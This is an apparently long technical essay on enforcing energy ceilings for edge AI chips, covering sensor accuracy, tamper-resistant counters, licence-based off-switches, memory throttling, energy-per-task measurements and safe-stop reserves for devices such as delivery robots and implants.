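Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so the energy a chip uses between time 0 and time T is its power added up over that time:

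E = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt

A **power cap** limits P at each moment, while an **energy ceiling** limits E over a task or a period. A limit on **energy per inference** applies to the joules used in one run of the model, such as processing one camera frame.

Suppose the delivery robot's chip draws 10 W and its detector processes ten frames a second. The chip then uses 1 J per frame, or 864,000 J over a full day. It would reach a daily limit of 500,000 J after about 14 hours. A limit of 1 J per frame would let it run indefinitely, because that limit doesn't restrict how many frames the detector processes.

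Suppose a chip draws 10 W, of which 2 W is constant and 8 W depends on the work. It finishes a task in 10 seconds and uses 100 J. At half the clock speed and the same voltage, the 8 W falls to 4 W, so the chip draws 6 W, but the task takes 20 seconds and uses 120 J. A power cap of 7 W would rule out the fast run and allow the slow one, even though the slow one uses more energy. An energy limit of 110 J per task would allow the fast run and rule out the slow one.

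Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use a standard formula that explains this:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

Here C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits (how much charge they store per volt), α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and P_stat is the constant part of the power. Halving f halves the first term but doubles the time the task takes, so switching still uses 80 J. The chip draws the constant part for twice as long, which uses 40 J instead of 20 J.

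Lowering the voltage can reverse the result. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that modern accelerators vary their voltage by about 10% either side of 1 V. Dropping from 1.1 V to 0.9 V would cut the switching energy by a third, so the slow run would use about 94 J.

What the chip does after the task also matters. If the fast chip sits idle at 2 W for another 10 seconds, it too has used 120 J after 20 seconds. The slow run therefore uses more of a per-task ceiling but the same amount of a per-period ceiling, unless the fast chip can switch itself off. Kashif and colleagues do not choose between the two.

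### The five parts of a ceiling

A working energy limit needs a sensor to measure power, a counter that adds up the energy used and keeps its total through a restart, a threshold, a response when the total reaches that threshold, and someone with the authority to reset the counter.

A designer could build each part using fixed circuitry, fuses, firmware or ordinary software. Fixed circuitry never changes after manufacture. Fuses are tiny links that the factory, or sometimes the chip itself, can blow once to store a bit permanently. Firmware is low-level code, which many chips accept only if the manufacturer has signed it. Ordinary software is code that the device's administrator can replace.

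| Part | Fixed circuitry | Fuses | Firmware | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures the current | Store each chip's calibration | Corrects and combines readings | Reads the result, but can misreport it |
| Counter | Adds continuously, but usually forgets at power-off | Record a few large steps for good | Saves exact totals in protected memory | Saves totals in a file that the owner can replace |
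| Threshold | The same in every chip for life | Set once for each product | Changes with a signed update | Changes whenever the administrator likes |
| Response | Stops the chip almost at once | Disable the chip permanently | Slows the chip in stages | Chooses which work to drop |
| Reset | Follows a built-in rule | Possible only a limited number of times | Needs a signed message | Needs the administrator's password |

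A good design would probably combine these approaches. Fixed circuitry is the hardest to alter, but this also makes its mistakes the hardest to correct, and it is slow to introduce. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that new governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. That estimate covers data centres. The change could be slower in cars and medical implants, which often stay in use longer than AI accelerators.

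### How accurate are the sensors?

Many chips' power sensors use a shunt resistor, a component with a tiny, known resistance. The sensor measures the voltage drop across the resistor, calculates the current from it and multiplies the current by the supply voltage to get the power. For example, a drop of 10 millivolts across 5 milliohms means a current of 2 A, which at 12 V gives 24 W.

The most thorough tests are of graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres and desktop computers. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found errors of roughly 5% of the reading, rather than the flat 5 W given in Nvidia's documentation. With a 5% error in either direction, a chip with a ceiling of 500,000 J would stop between about 476,000 and 526,000 J, which seems accurate enough for most rules.

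Gaps in the readings are a bigger problem. On Nvidia's A100 and H100, each reading covered only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. If a chip drew 100 W during those 25 milliseconds and 400 W during the other 75, the sensor would report 100 W when the average was 325 W. In tests with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%. Yang and colleagues reduced that to below 5% by adding short delays that shifted the load's timing, but a governance limit can't rely on the operator to do that.

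A counter that adds up energy continuously in hardware should avoid these gaps. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have one that counts in millijoules, though it was missing from the workstation and consumer cards checked for *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026). In *MelT* (2026), a comparison of audio-processing methods, the counter agreed with power multiplied by time to within 1%, but both figures came from Nvidia's own instruments, so the comparison could miss an error they share. Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for the counter on the A100.

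Edge devices vary more. Shalavi, Khoshsirat and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Calibration of Power Measurements from Internal Power Sensors*, tested four of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, against an external oscilloscope. The built-in sensors missed up to half of the actual power. Fortunately, the error was steady enough for a simple formula to correct. For the Jetson Xavier NX, it is

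actual power = 1.10 × reading + 3.13 W

so a reading of 5 W means about 8.6 W. After correction, the errors were within 3% on all four boards. In *PolyThrottle* (2023), external readings from Jetson boards were only about 10% above the internal ones.

Some of the missing power may go to parts of the board that the sensor doesn't cover, or to losses in the power supply. A ceiling on the AI chip alone might reasonably leave those out. The designer has to decide what the ceiling covers and protect the correction formula from tampering. If the formula is in ordinary software, someone could change 1.10 to 0.55 and delete the 3.13 W, which would make the Xavier NX appear to use less than a third of its actual power at that reading.

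Some edge devices, such as the Raspberry Pi 4, have no built-in power sensor. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) therefore had to use an external meter to measure the energy that board needed to size cucumbers with a camera. An energy limit on the board would need extra hardware.

The same work uses a somewhat different amount of energy when a chip is hot. *Kareus* (2026), which measures the energy used in training large models, lets a GPU cool for five seconds between tests so that heat doesn't skew the results. A delivery robot has to work in hot weather, so a tight limit on energy per frame might fail in July even if it worked in April.

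Precise sensors can also weaken the enclave meant to protect the log. Under certain conditions, an attacker can infer secrets from a processor's energy readings, according to Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*. Intel (2022) therefore adds random noise to the energy figures that software can read when its SGX enclaves are enabled. The circuitry that enforces an energy limit could still use exact readings internally and release only an hourly total.

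### Keeping count through a restart

Adding up the energy used is easy. At a power draw of 10 W, each reading from a sensor that reports every tenth of a second adds 1 J to the total. A 32-bit counter in millijoules would overflow after about five days at that rate, so the robot needs a larger one, which takes very little extra hardware.

Keeping the total when the power is off is harder. Nvidia's energy counter resets to zero whenever the driver software reloads. If a daily ceiling relied on that counter, the delivery company could restart the robot at lunchtime and get a second day's energy allowance.

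Flash memory keeps its contents without power but wears out as it is rewritten. If a memory cell lasts for 100,000 rewrites, saving the energy total to it every second would wear it out in 28 hours. Saving every ten minutes would make it last almost two years, but a restart could then erase the record of up to 6,000 J. The firmware can prevent this by recording the next 6,000 J as used before the chip uses them. The company can then lose some of its unused allowance in a restart, but the record won't omit any energy the chip has used.

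Fuses wouldn't wear out in this way, and nobody can practically restore a blown one. The robot's chip would use 438 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in five years of continuous work at 10 W, so 438 fuses could record its lifetime use, one kWh at a time. But one kWh lasts this chip more than four days, so the fuses would be far too coarse for a daily ceiling.

A daily ceiling also needs a trustworthy clock, since anyone who could move the clock forward could use the next day's allowance early. The enclave's timer could serve as this clock if a small battery kept it running while the robot was off.

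An energy ceiling per task is hard to enforce because software usually decides where one task ends and the next begins, and splitting one task into two would double the allowance. A limit per camera frame is easier to enforce if the camera itself numbers the frames. In general, a ceiling per time period looks more practical for hardware, because a clock is easier to protect from tampering than the way software divides work into tasks.

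### The limits that chips already have

Many processors already respond automatically when their power passes a threshold. Intel's datasheet for its 12th-generation Core processors describes two power limits and a setting for the period over which the chip averages its power. If power goes too high, the processor can drop below the speed the operating system requested. Firmware can set the limits when the computer starts and then lock them, so software can read but not change them until the next restart.

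Intel's power limit is a useful model for a governance limit because circuitry enforces the threshold and ordinary software can't raise it. But it doesn't cap total energy use. A 10 W limit averaged over 30 seconds allows 300 J every 30 seconds indefinitely. To turn it into an energy ceiling, Intel would have to add a count of energy used that survives a restart and a rule for what happens when the count reaches the ceiling.

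The same chip may also need different energy limits in a doorbell and a car. Eight fuses, set at the factory, could select one of 256 limits. If blowing a fuse could only lower the limit, nobody could raise it later. But then the robot could never have a higher limit, even if the city approved a better detector that needed more energy. Signed firmware would allow that change, but anyone who stole the signing key could make it too.

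When the count approaches the ceiling, the chip can slow down, refuse new work or stop. Suppose the robot has 6,000 J left and 20 minutes until the next allowance, so it can draw an average of 5 W. The constant 2 W takes 2,400 J and leaves 3,600 J for the detector. If each frame uses 0.8 J on top of the constant power, the robot can process 3.75 frames a second instead of ten, and should presumably drive more slowly as well.

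Refusing new work is less disruptive, but it requires estimating how much energy the work will take. A half-hour delivery at 10 W takes 18,000 J, so the robot should refuse the order before it leaves the depot. Stopping is the easiest response to enforce and the most dangerous on a road. The designer could reserve 1,200 J, enough for two minutes at full power, so that the robot can reach a safe place.

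Fixed circuitry can cut the power very quickly but can't detect whether the robot is on a crossing. The robot's software can detect this, but the company could rewrite it to ignore the limit. A sensible design therefore lets the software respond first and has the circuitry cut the power only when the reserve runs out.

### Slowing a chip through its memory

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a chip by restricting its access to memory instead of lowering its clock speed. This would slow AI work without shutting down everything else on the chip. Their evidence comes from a simulation of the A100, a data-centre chip.

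The researchers compared controls on several kinds of memory and chose four. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. They reduce the cache's size, delay the data it returns or limit how often it can return data. The fourth restricts access to shared memory, a smaller and faster store inside each core.

The effects depend on whether a language model is reading a prompt or generating text. When it reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and reuses a lot of data, so a smaller cache greatly reduces performance. When it generates text, it spends more time waiting for data, so delays matter more. The table shows how much performance fell when Ma and colleagues cut each resource to one eighth, or made the delay eight times as long.

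| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and 10,000 of them would add very little to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each control switches in a single clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. It settles most slowly after the cache is shrunk, because old data remains usable until new data replaces it. Ma and colleagues give the 80,000 cycles as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz they would take about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be short enough for an energy ceiling.

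The controls were also fairly selective. Six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing, mostly slowed much less than the language models, whereas switching off cores slowed nearly everything. This could be valuable in a robot, where one chip might run both a voice assistant and emergency braking. Ma and colleagues did not simulate a pedestrian detector, though, so it is unclear how much the controls would slow one.

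The four controls limit speed, not energy, and could easily increase the energy used per task. An 80% loss of performance makes a task take five times as long. On the 10 W chip from the earlier example, the task would take 50 seconds, and the constant 2 W would use 100 J. If switching still used 80 J, the total would be 180 J instead of 100 J. The total could be higher when the cache shrinks, because the chip fetches more data from main memory, which uses far more energy per access than the cache. The controls could still help a robot stay within a daily ceiling by reducing its average power, but they would be a poor way to enforce a ceiling per task.

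Ma and colleagues do not specify what should trigger the slowdown. A joule counter could trigger it, for example by tightening the controls one step at 80% of the daily energy allowance and another step at 90%.

### Allowances that run out

The most detailed plans for the remaining part, a reset that the operator can't perform alone, come from research on licences for data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a licensing system into licences, meters and throttling actions.

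*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that could run on existing chips. A regulator signs a small licence file that names one chip, includes a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles. For example, 10¹⁵ cycles would last 11.6 days at 1 GHz. The chip checks the signature, records the licence as used and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

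Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. A chip also tends to have several clocks, so it can compare them to detect tampering. But cycles are a poor substitute for joules. In the earlier example, the fast and slow runs take the same number of cycles, but the slow one uses 20% more energy.

The chip could prevent licences from being reused by blowing a fuse for each one. Petrie expects existing chips to have perhaps tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. A chip with 100 would run out in less than two years with weekly licences, or in about eight years with monthly ones. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, unless the chip has rewritable memory that outsiders can't alter.

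Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the limit into circuitry and spreads it across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks each control something the chip can't work without, such as a switch that routes data. Each block works like this:

1. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
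3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks it with a public key built into its circuitry.
4. A valid licence raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the work.

An old licence won't work again because the random number is fresh, so the block doesn't have to keep any data while the power is off. It also stores no secret that a thief could copy. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

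Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. On a smaller edge chip with 5 billion transistors, they would use 8%. The designer could keep the share at 0.5% by using only about 625 blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer circuits to defeat.

Starting from zero at each restart suits a data centre with a permanent connection better than a robot that restarts in a tunnel. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and, in an emergency, carrying them to the chip on a storage device. But these licences would still disappear when the power fails. An edge version would probably need some protected memory so that a robot could restart after a flat battery without a new licence.

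### Counting joules instead of operations

Granting joules would hardly change the licence, which is only a signed number, but it would change the meter a lot. A security block can count the operations that pass through it, but it cannot directly measure the energy they use, because electricity reaches the whole chip through shared supply lines. Thousands of blocks would therefore depend on one or a few power sensors. Someone who falsified a sensor's readings would feed false data to every block that relied on it, so the design would lose much of the benefit of having so many blocks.

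Each block could instead estimate energy from its operations, as some older and cheaper Nvidia GPUs estimate their power from circuit activity. But the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, so 1 J could power anywhere from 51 billion to about 1.3 trillion operations. The format used to store numbers made the most difference, and a block could allow for that. Even within a single 16-bit format, though, the energy varied by a factor of two, mainly because of which numbers were multiplied.

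A joule allowance also runs down while the chip is idle. The robot's constant 2 W would use 86,400 J in 12 hours of standby, about a sixth of a daily ceiling of 500,000 J. Subtracting a fixed amount for idle power would be inaccurate because idle power varies. Kimpson and colleagues recorded 63 to 96 W on idle A100s, with the highest figure just after heavy work. It seems simpler to count all the energy used and set a higher ceiling.

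Petrie's suggestion of comparing several meters would still help, but the comparison would have to allow larger differences between readings. Two sensors with errors of 5% can differ by about 10% without any tampering, so an attacker who shifted one reading by less than that might go unnoticed. With a digital count of clock cycles, an attacker could change the reading much less without being noticed.

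### Has anyone built one?

No AI chip appears to have an energy limit suitable for governance. A chip with such a limit would keep a protected total of the joules it had used, even through restarts, act on that total, and let only an authorised outsider extend the limit. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms does not include this kind of limit. Existing chips have some of the parts, mainly sensors, temporary counters and power caps, but their makers designed these to control heat, save battery power and help programmers.

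Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of a separate device that monitors an AI accelerator using high-resolution power measurements. They consider power a useful check because it is hard to falsify without altering the hardware. But their aim is to verify what a chip is doing, and they do not present the device as a way to limit energy use.

Prepaid household electricity meters come closer. In many countries, they accept a 20-digit code that adds a set number of kilowatt-hours and works only once, on one meter. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts off the supply. Such a meter enforces an energy limit with a sensor, a persistent count, a threshold and a response, and an outside authority can extend the limit.

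The protected part can also run on cheap hardware. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, 2026) describes a class of low-power microcontrollers on which a smart meter can measure energy, calculate bills and hold its keys inside an enclave. The example microcontroller runs at 110 MHz with 256 kilobytes of working memory, far less than the boards used to test EmLog and OmniLog.

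A robot maker could put a similar meter between the battery and the AI computer, leaving the motors and brakes on a separate supply. The meter would work with any AI chip, so the robot maker wouldn't have to wait for Nvidia or Intel to design a new one. But it would be easier to bypass than a circuit inside the chip, because anyone who opened the casing could run a wire around the meter.

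## What would an energy limit prevent?

An energy ceiling limits how much work a device can do. If a task takes at least e joules and the device may spend E joules, the number of tasks it can complete, N, has an upper bound:

N ≤ E ÷ e

The delivery robot's detector uses 1 J per frame, so a daily ceiling of 500,000 J allows at most 500,000 frames. This bound holds only if no detector could do the task with less than 1 J per frame. If the company finds one that needs 0.25 J per frame, the same ceiling allows two million frames.

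The formula doesn't depend on the task. Reading a house number and deciding to drive into a crowd might each require processing one frame. An energy limit could therefore restrain dangerous behaviour only if dangerous or highly capable AI reliably used more energy than harmless AI.

### How much work does a joule buy?

Kashif and colleagues give two comparisons of energy use, and both look less dramatic in the original sources. They say recognizing a handwritten digit takes about 0.0025 millijoules (mJ) on Intel's Loihi 2 chip and 10 to 30 mJ on graphics processors (GPUs). At those rates, one joule would be enough to recognize 400,000 digits on Loihi 2 but only 33 to 100 on a GPU.

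They cite the 2024 journal version of a preprint by Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2021), *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware*. That experiment ran on the original Loihi, using a Nahuku32 board, which *Reservoir based spiking models for univariate Time Series Classification* describes as built with Loihi-1 chips.

The 0.0025 mJ also covers only the extra energy the chip's neuron circuits used while working. The whole board drew 1.019 W for 0.169 milliseconds, or about 0.17 mJ per digit, which lowers the figure to about 5,800 digits per joule. The preprint's GPU measurements are for training, not recognition, and come to 19 mJ per image when the GPU handled one image at a time and 0.19 mJ when it handled 100 together. A camera that has to react to each image as it arrives can't wait for 100, so Loihi's advantage is probably real for edge devices, but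 it is much smaller than Kashif and colleagues suggest.

Their other comparison is between IBM's NorthPole, at 42.19 tokens per joule, and Nvidia's H100, at 0.58. One watt-hour (3,600 J) would produce about 152,000 tokens on NorthPole and 2,100 on the H100. But in the tests by Appuswamy and colleagues, NorthPole served 28 requests at once and the H100 served one. With 16 requests, the H100 reached 4.78 tokens per joule. Nvidia's smaller L4 reached 19.18 with 64 requests, although each user then waited 47 times as long for a token as on NorthPole. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for the signals passing through the model, while the GPUs used 16-bit numbers. The researchers assumed that each GPU's power draw stayed the same however busy it was, which probably overstates the H100's energy use on a single request.

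The number of tokens per joule depends as much on the model and where power is measured as on the chip. DeBole and colleagues ran a larger model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, on 84 NorthPole cards. The system produced 9,552 tokens a second and drew 10 kW, or about one token per joule. The 10 kW includes the servers and their fans, which the 42.19 figure excludes.

None of these machines would fit in a delivery robot. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) measured two small boards that would: a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on AI chip and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. They put the meter at the power input so that it covered the whole device. On the Raspberry Pi, they ran the models on both the AI chip and the ordinary processor. They left the AI chip attached throughout, so the figures for the ordinary processor include the chip's idle power. The last three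 rows of the table give their results for a text model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Requests at once | Power counted | Tokens per watt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 3 billion | 28 | Cards only | 152,000 |
| L4 | 3 billion | 64 | Card only | 69,000 |
| H100 | 3 billion | 16 | Card only | 17,200 |
| H100 | 3 billion | 1 | Card only | 2,100 |
| NorthPole | 8 billion | 28 | Whole servers | 3,400 |
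| Raspberry Pi 5, using its AI chip | 1.5 billion | 1 | Whole device | 8,500 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, using its GPU | 1.5 billion | 1 | Whole device | 6,100 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, using its ordinary processor | 1.5 billion | 1 | Whole device, including the idle AI chip | 3,100 |

Other recent measurements on small boards are in a similar range. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.45 to 0.96 J per token for four language models on a Jetson Orin Nano, or 3,750 to 8,000 tokens per watt-hour. These figures come from the board's own sensors, and Liao and colleagues found that the sensors on a similar board read about a quarter too low.

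The energy needed per task varies even on one device running one model. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) tested differently worded prompts on a Pixel 8 Pro phone. When yes-or-no questions contained extraneous wording, one model used about 3.7 times as much energy to generate its answers, mainly because the answers grew from 56 tokens to 166. A regulator who calculated an energy ceiling from the wordy prompts would allow several times as many concisely worded questions as intended.

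### Energy as a stand-in for capability or risk

Liao and colleagues also asked a model questions about pictures. Each question took an average of 212 J on the Raspberry Pi's ordinary processor and 64 J with the AI chip. The model answered 60% of the gradable questions correctly either way, so the ordinary processor used 3.3 times as much energy for the same accuracy.

Energy is not a reliable measure of computation either. OLMoE, one of the models that Alfarizy and colleagues tested, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token. It should need roughly as much arithmetic as a conventional model with 1 billion parameters, yet it used 2.1 times as much energy. The researchers attribute this largely to having to keep all the parameters in memory.

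Ansari notes that a data centre's power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. A small device's power supply would presumably reveal no more about what the computation is for.

The link between energy and risk is weaker still, because a computer can direct a dangerous action on very little energy. *Neurorobotic reinforcement learning for domains with parametrical uncertainty* reports that a network trained to control a robot in an insertion task used a measured 53 microjoules per decision on a Loihi 2 chip, not counting the chip's constant power. At 100 decisions a second, that comes to about 460 J a day, less than a thousandth of the delivery robot's ceiling. The motors would use far more, but a ceiling on the AI chip doesn't cover them.

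Harmful answers from a language model are no easier to block. At 64 J per question, a limit of 500,000 J a day allows about 7,800 answers, and one of them might be enough to help someone commit a crime. Any limit low enough to prevent that answer would also prevent all the useful ones. A limit is more relevant to harms that require volume, such as sending thousands of fraudulent messages or checking every passing face against a database.

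### A fixed ceiling loosens with time

Better software and chips reduce e, so a ceiling that never changes allows more work each year. If the energy per task starts at e₀ and halves every h years, the bound after t years is

N ≤ (E ÷ e₀) × 2^(t/h)

If the energy needed for a given amount of work halves every two years, the same limit allows 2⁵ = 32 times as much work after ten years. The robot could then process 16 million frames a day instead of 500,000. Since its camera takes only 864,000 frames a day, the company could use the remaining capacity for a larger detector or for something the city never considered.

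Two years may be an overestimate. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models small enough to run locally, and the chips they ran on, from 2023 to 2025. Average accuracy divided by average energy per question rose 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. A device already in use can install a new model but not a new chip, so its energy limit would in effect have loosened by a factor of roughly 3.1. These figures count only the AI processor's energy.

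An energy limit might continue to restrict how many facts a device can supply without looking them up, while restricting its reasoning less and less. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the model size needed for a given level of performance halves about every three months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such trend for factual recall across 100 open-weight models. Newer models of a given size reasoned better but recalled no more facts.

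The city could lower the limit on a schedule to compensate, but devices don't all improve at the same rate. If it halves the limit every two years, a robot whose maker has stopped issuing updates will work half as long each day, though it is no more dangerous than before. If it lowers the limit only for new robots, operators have a reason to keep old ones running.

### Splitting the work

An energy limit on each device doesn't cap the total for a group of devices. Ten cameras with 50,000 J each can together use 500,000 J, and a maker could fit two AI chips in one robot and claim an allowance for each. Placing the meter at the battery would solve the second problem by counting both chips' energy together. Limiting a whole fleet would require someone to track the number of devices and their combined energy use.

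Sending work to a server is easier, and the device's energy limit doesn't count the server's energy. The device can also do part of the work itself. In speculative decoding, a small model on the device guesses the next few tokens and a larger model on a server accepts or corrects them. *ConfigSpec* (2026) measured about 0.6 J per accepted token on a Jetson and 0.9 to 1.3 J on a Raspberry Pi 5, using the smallest draft models. The Jetson figure is within the range that Alfarizy and colleagues found for small models working alone. The device's measured energy use therefore looks much the same whether the user gets the small model's answers or the large one's.

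A strict ceiling could encourage moving the robot's computation to a data centre. This might save electricity, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same models. But street footage that would have stayed on the robot would travel to a server, and the robot would depend on its network connection. To prevent this, the city would have to restrict what the robot sends as well as how much energy it uses.

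### What a ceiling can bound

An energy limit is best at stopping a device from doing far more work than normal. A software fault might make a doorbell camera analyse the same picture all night, or a hacker might use the camera to guess passwords. The limit would stop either one, even if nobody had identified the cause.

An energy limit prevents more when a device's normal use is far below its maximum. The delivery robot can use at most 864,000 J a day at 10 W, so a daily limit of 500,000 J cuts the worst case by only 42%. Heat also limits how fast some devices can run. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the Raspberry Pi's processor began slowing down after 14 to 17 minutes of continuous load and eventually generated tokens about 24% more slowly. A limit can cut more of the worst case for doorbell cameras and other devices that mostly wait.

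A device also uses energy while idle. A home camera built like the Raspberry Pi with the AI chip would draw 4.57 W with the picture model loaded but idle, or about 395,000 J a day. Each question adds only about 20 J. A ceiling of 400,000 J a day would therefore allow roughly 260 questions, which should be plenty for a household, and would prevent the camera from answering the 8,900 or so it could otherwise handle. But a 5% error in the meter is 20,000 J, or 1,000 questions. The ceiling could reliably detect round-the-clock surveillance, but not an increase from 50 questions a day to several hundred. Metering the AI chip separately would help, as would switching it off between questions.

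Retraining on the device is another sustained use that a ceiling can restrict. By the usual rule of thumb, training on an example takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so the robot would need roughly 3 J per frame. One pass through a full day's 864,000 frames would take 2.6 million J, more than five days' allowance. But training ten times on 1,000 selected frames would take only 30,000 J. The ceiling would therefore prevent wholesale retraining but not a small change, which can be enough to stop a detector from triggering the brakes.

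On a neuromorphic chip, an energy limit on the neuron circuits may distinguish learning from recognition alone far better than a limit on the whole device. While learning, Renner and colleagues' network used 0.59 mJ per image in the neuron circuits, about 240 times as much as a stripped-down version that only recognised digits. Power measured at the board rose by just 31%, from 1.02 to 1.33 W, because most of it was constant.

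An energy limit's firmest guarantee is a cap on electricity use. Under a limit of 500,000 J a day, a robot's AI chip can use at most about 51 kWh a year, and a million such chips can use at most 51 GWh. Unlike estimates based on typical use, these maximums hold even if the software or the robots' tasks change. They don't include energy for the motors, the servers or the manufacture of the robots.

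### When the limit stops something important

An energy limit can also cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. The robot may reach its limit halfway across a road, or a medical implant may do so while a patient depends on it. This is more likely in difficult conditions, such as snow or a crowd, which may require more computation just when a mistake would be most serious.

Slowing down is safer than stopping, but it also has hazards. At 6 km/h and ten frames a second, the robot travels 17 centimetres between frames. If it saves energy by processing only 3.75 frames a second, it travels 44 centimetres between frames, and would have to slow to about 2.3 km/h to get back to 17 centimetres.

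A device near its energy limit should decline a question it doesn't have enough energy to finish answering, because cutting an answer short can be worse than refusing. When Liao and colleagues reduced the picture model's maximum answer length on the Jetson from 256 tokens to 32, average energy fell from about 65 J to 25 J, but accuracy halved from 64% to 32% because a typical answer needed about 120 tokens. They tested each setting once on 25 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

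The energy limit also gives attackers a new way to disable a device. Anyone who can send it long prompts can use up its allowance, and bystanders might do the same by repeatedly stepping in front of a robot that uses more energy around people. Giving each function its own allowance would limit the damage, because using up the voice assistant's allowance would not affect the pedestrian detector.

The main safeguard is an energy reserve for reaching safety, like the robot's 1,200 J. In general, it should be at least

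reserve = highest power × longest time needed to reach safety

A car whose computer draws 200 W and might take five minutes to leave a tunnel would need a reserve of 60,000 J. UN Regulation 157 already requires automated lane-keeping systems to stop the car safely if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The maker could use the same manoeuvre when the computer's energy allowance runs low, as long as it starts while the full reserve remains.

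An implant may have no safe way to stop when it reaches its energy limit. A heart implant that uses AI to adjust its pacing could fall back to a fixed rhythm, produced by a simple circuit that the limit doesn't cover. If an implant has no acceptable fallback, a hard limit is difficult to justify, and an alert to the patient's doctor would be more sensible.

Any exemption can be abused. For example, a delivery company could gain a second energy allowance by calling ordinary journeys emergencies. The enclave should therefore log each use of the reserve, and the robot should move slowly and accept no new orders while using it. The enclave also needs its own small energy allowance. Otherwise the log could end when the robot shut down, and an investigator would have no record of whether it had stopped safely.

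### Publishing energy use instead

Kashif and colleagues also suggest that regulators could take the milder step of requiring makers of edge AI chips to publish the energy used to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They point to NeuroBench, a benchmark framework that a group of universities and companies proposed in 2023. They say its tasks range from recognising digits to interpreting gestures recorded by event-driven cameras, and that the results for each platform include accuracy, delay, power and total energy per sample.

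A published energy figure, like the label on a fridge, helps buyers choose and rewards makers for saving electricity, but it doesn't limit how the product is used. A robot with an excellent rating could still run all day, retrain itself or use a detector that the city had never approved. Unlike an enforced limit, though, a published figure can't strand a robot in the road, and it doesn't require a protected counter or an outside authority to reset that counter.

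The label would be useful only if everyone measured the same thing. Renner and colleagues' results for a single digit differ by a factor of about 70 depending on whether the meter covers the neuron circuits or the whole board. The choice of task can even reverse a ranking. For questions about one medium-sized picture, Liao and colleagues fitted these formulas, where n is the number of tokens in the answer:

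- Raspberry Pi with AI chip: energy = 10.31 J + 0.386 J × n
- Jetson with GPU: energy = 2.78 J + 0.563 J × n

For a 20-token answer, the Jetson uses 14 J and the Raspberry Pi 18 J. For a 120-token answer, the Jetson uses 70 J and the Raspberry Pi 57 J. The two boards use equal energy at about 42 tokens, so a benchmark with shorter answers would favour the Jetson and one with longer answers would favour the Raspberry Pi. The published figure should come with at least the task, the accuracy, the number of requests handled together and the parts of the device that the meter covered.

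Publication could also make a ceiling easier to set, because a regulator needs e to calculate E. The city could ask the robot's maker to measure the approved detector on a fixed set of street scenes. If the result is 1 J per frame, an eight-hour shift at ten frames a second takes 288,000 J, and a 20% margin for bad weather brings that to about 346,000 J. When an update lowers the energy per frame, the maker would publish the new figure, and the city could reduce the allowance at the next permit renewal.

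## Can these features be trusted when the operator holds the device?

Most enclaves sold for AI work depend on a guarded building for their security. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design for cloud servers assumes the software managing the server is hostile, but relies on whoever physically hosts the chip not to attack it. In a cloud, the same company usually runs that software and hosts the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) defends this trust on the grounds that a cloud provider caught tampering with a customer's machine would lose far more in reputation than it could gain.

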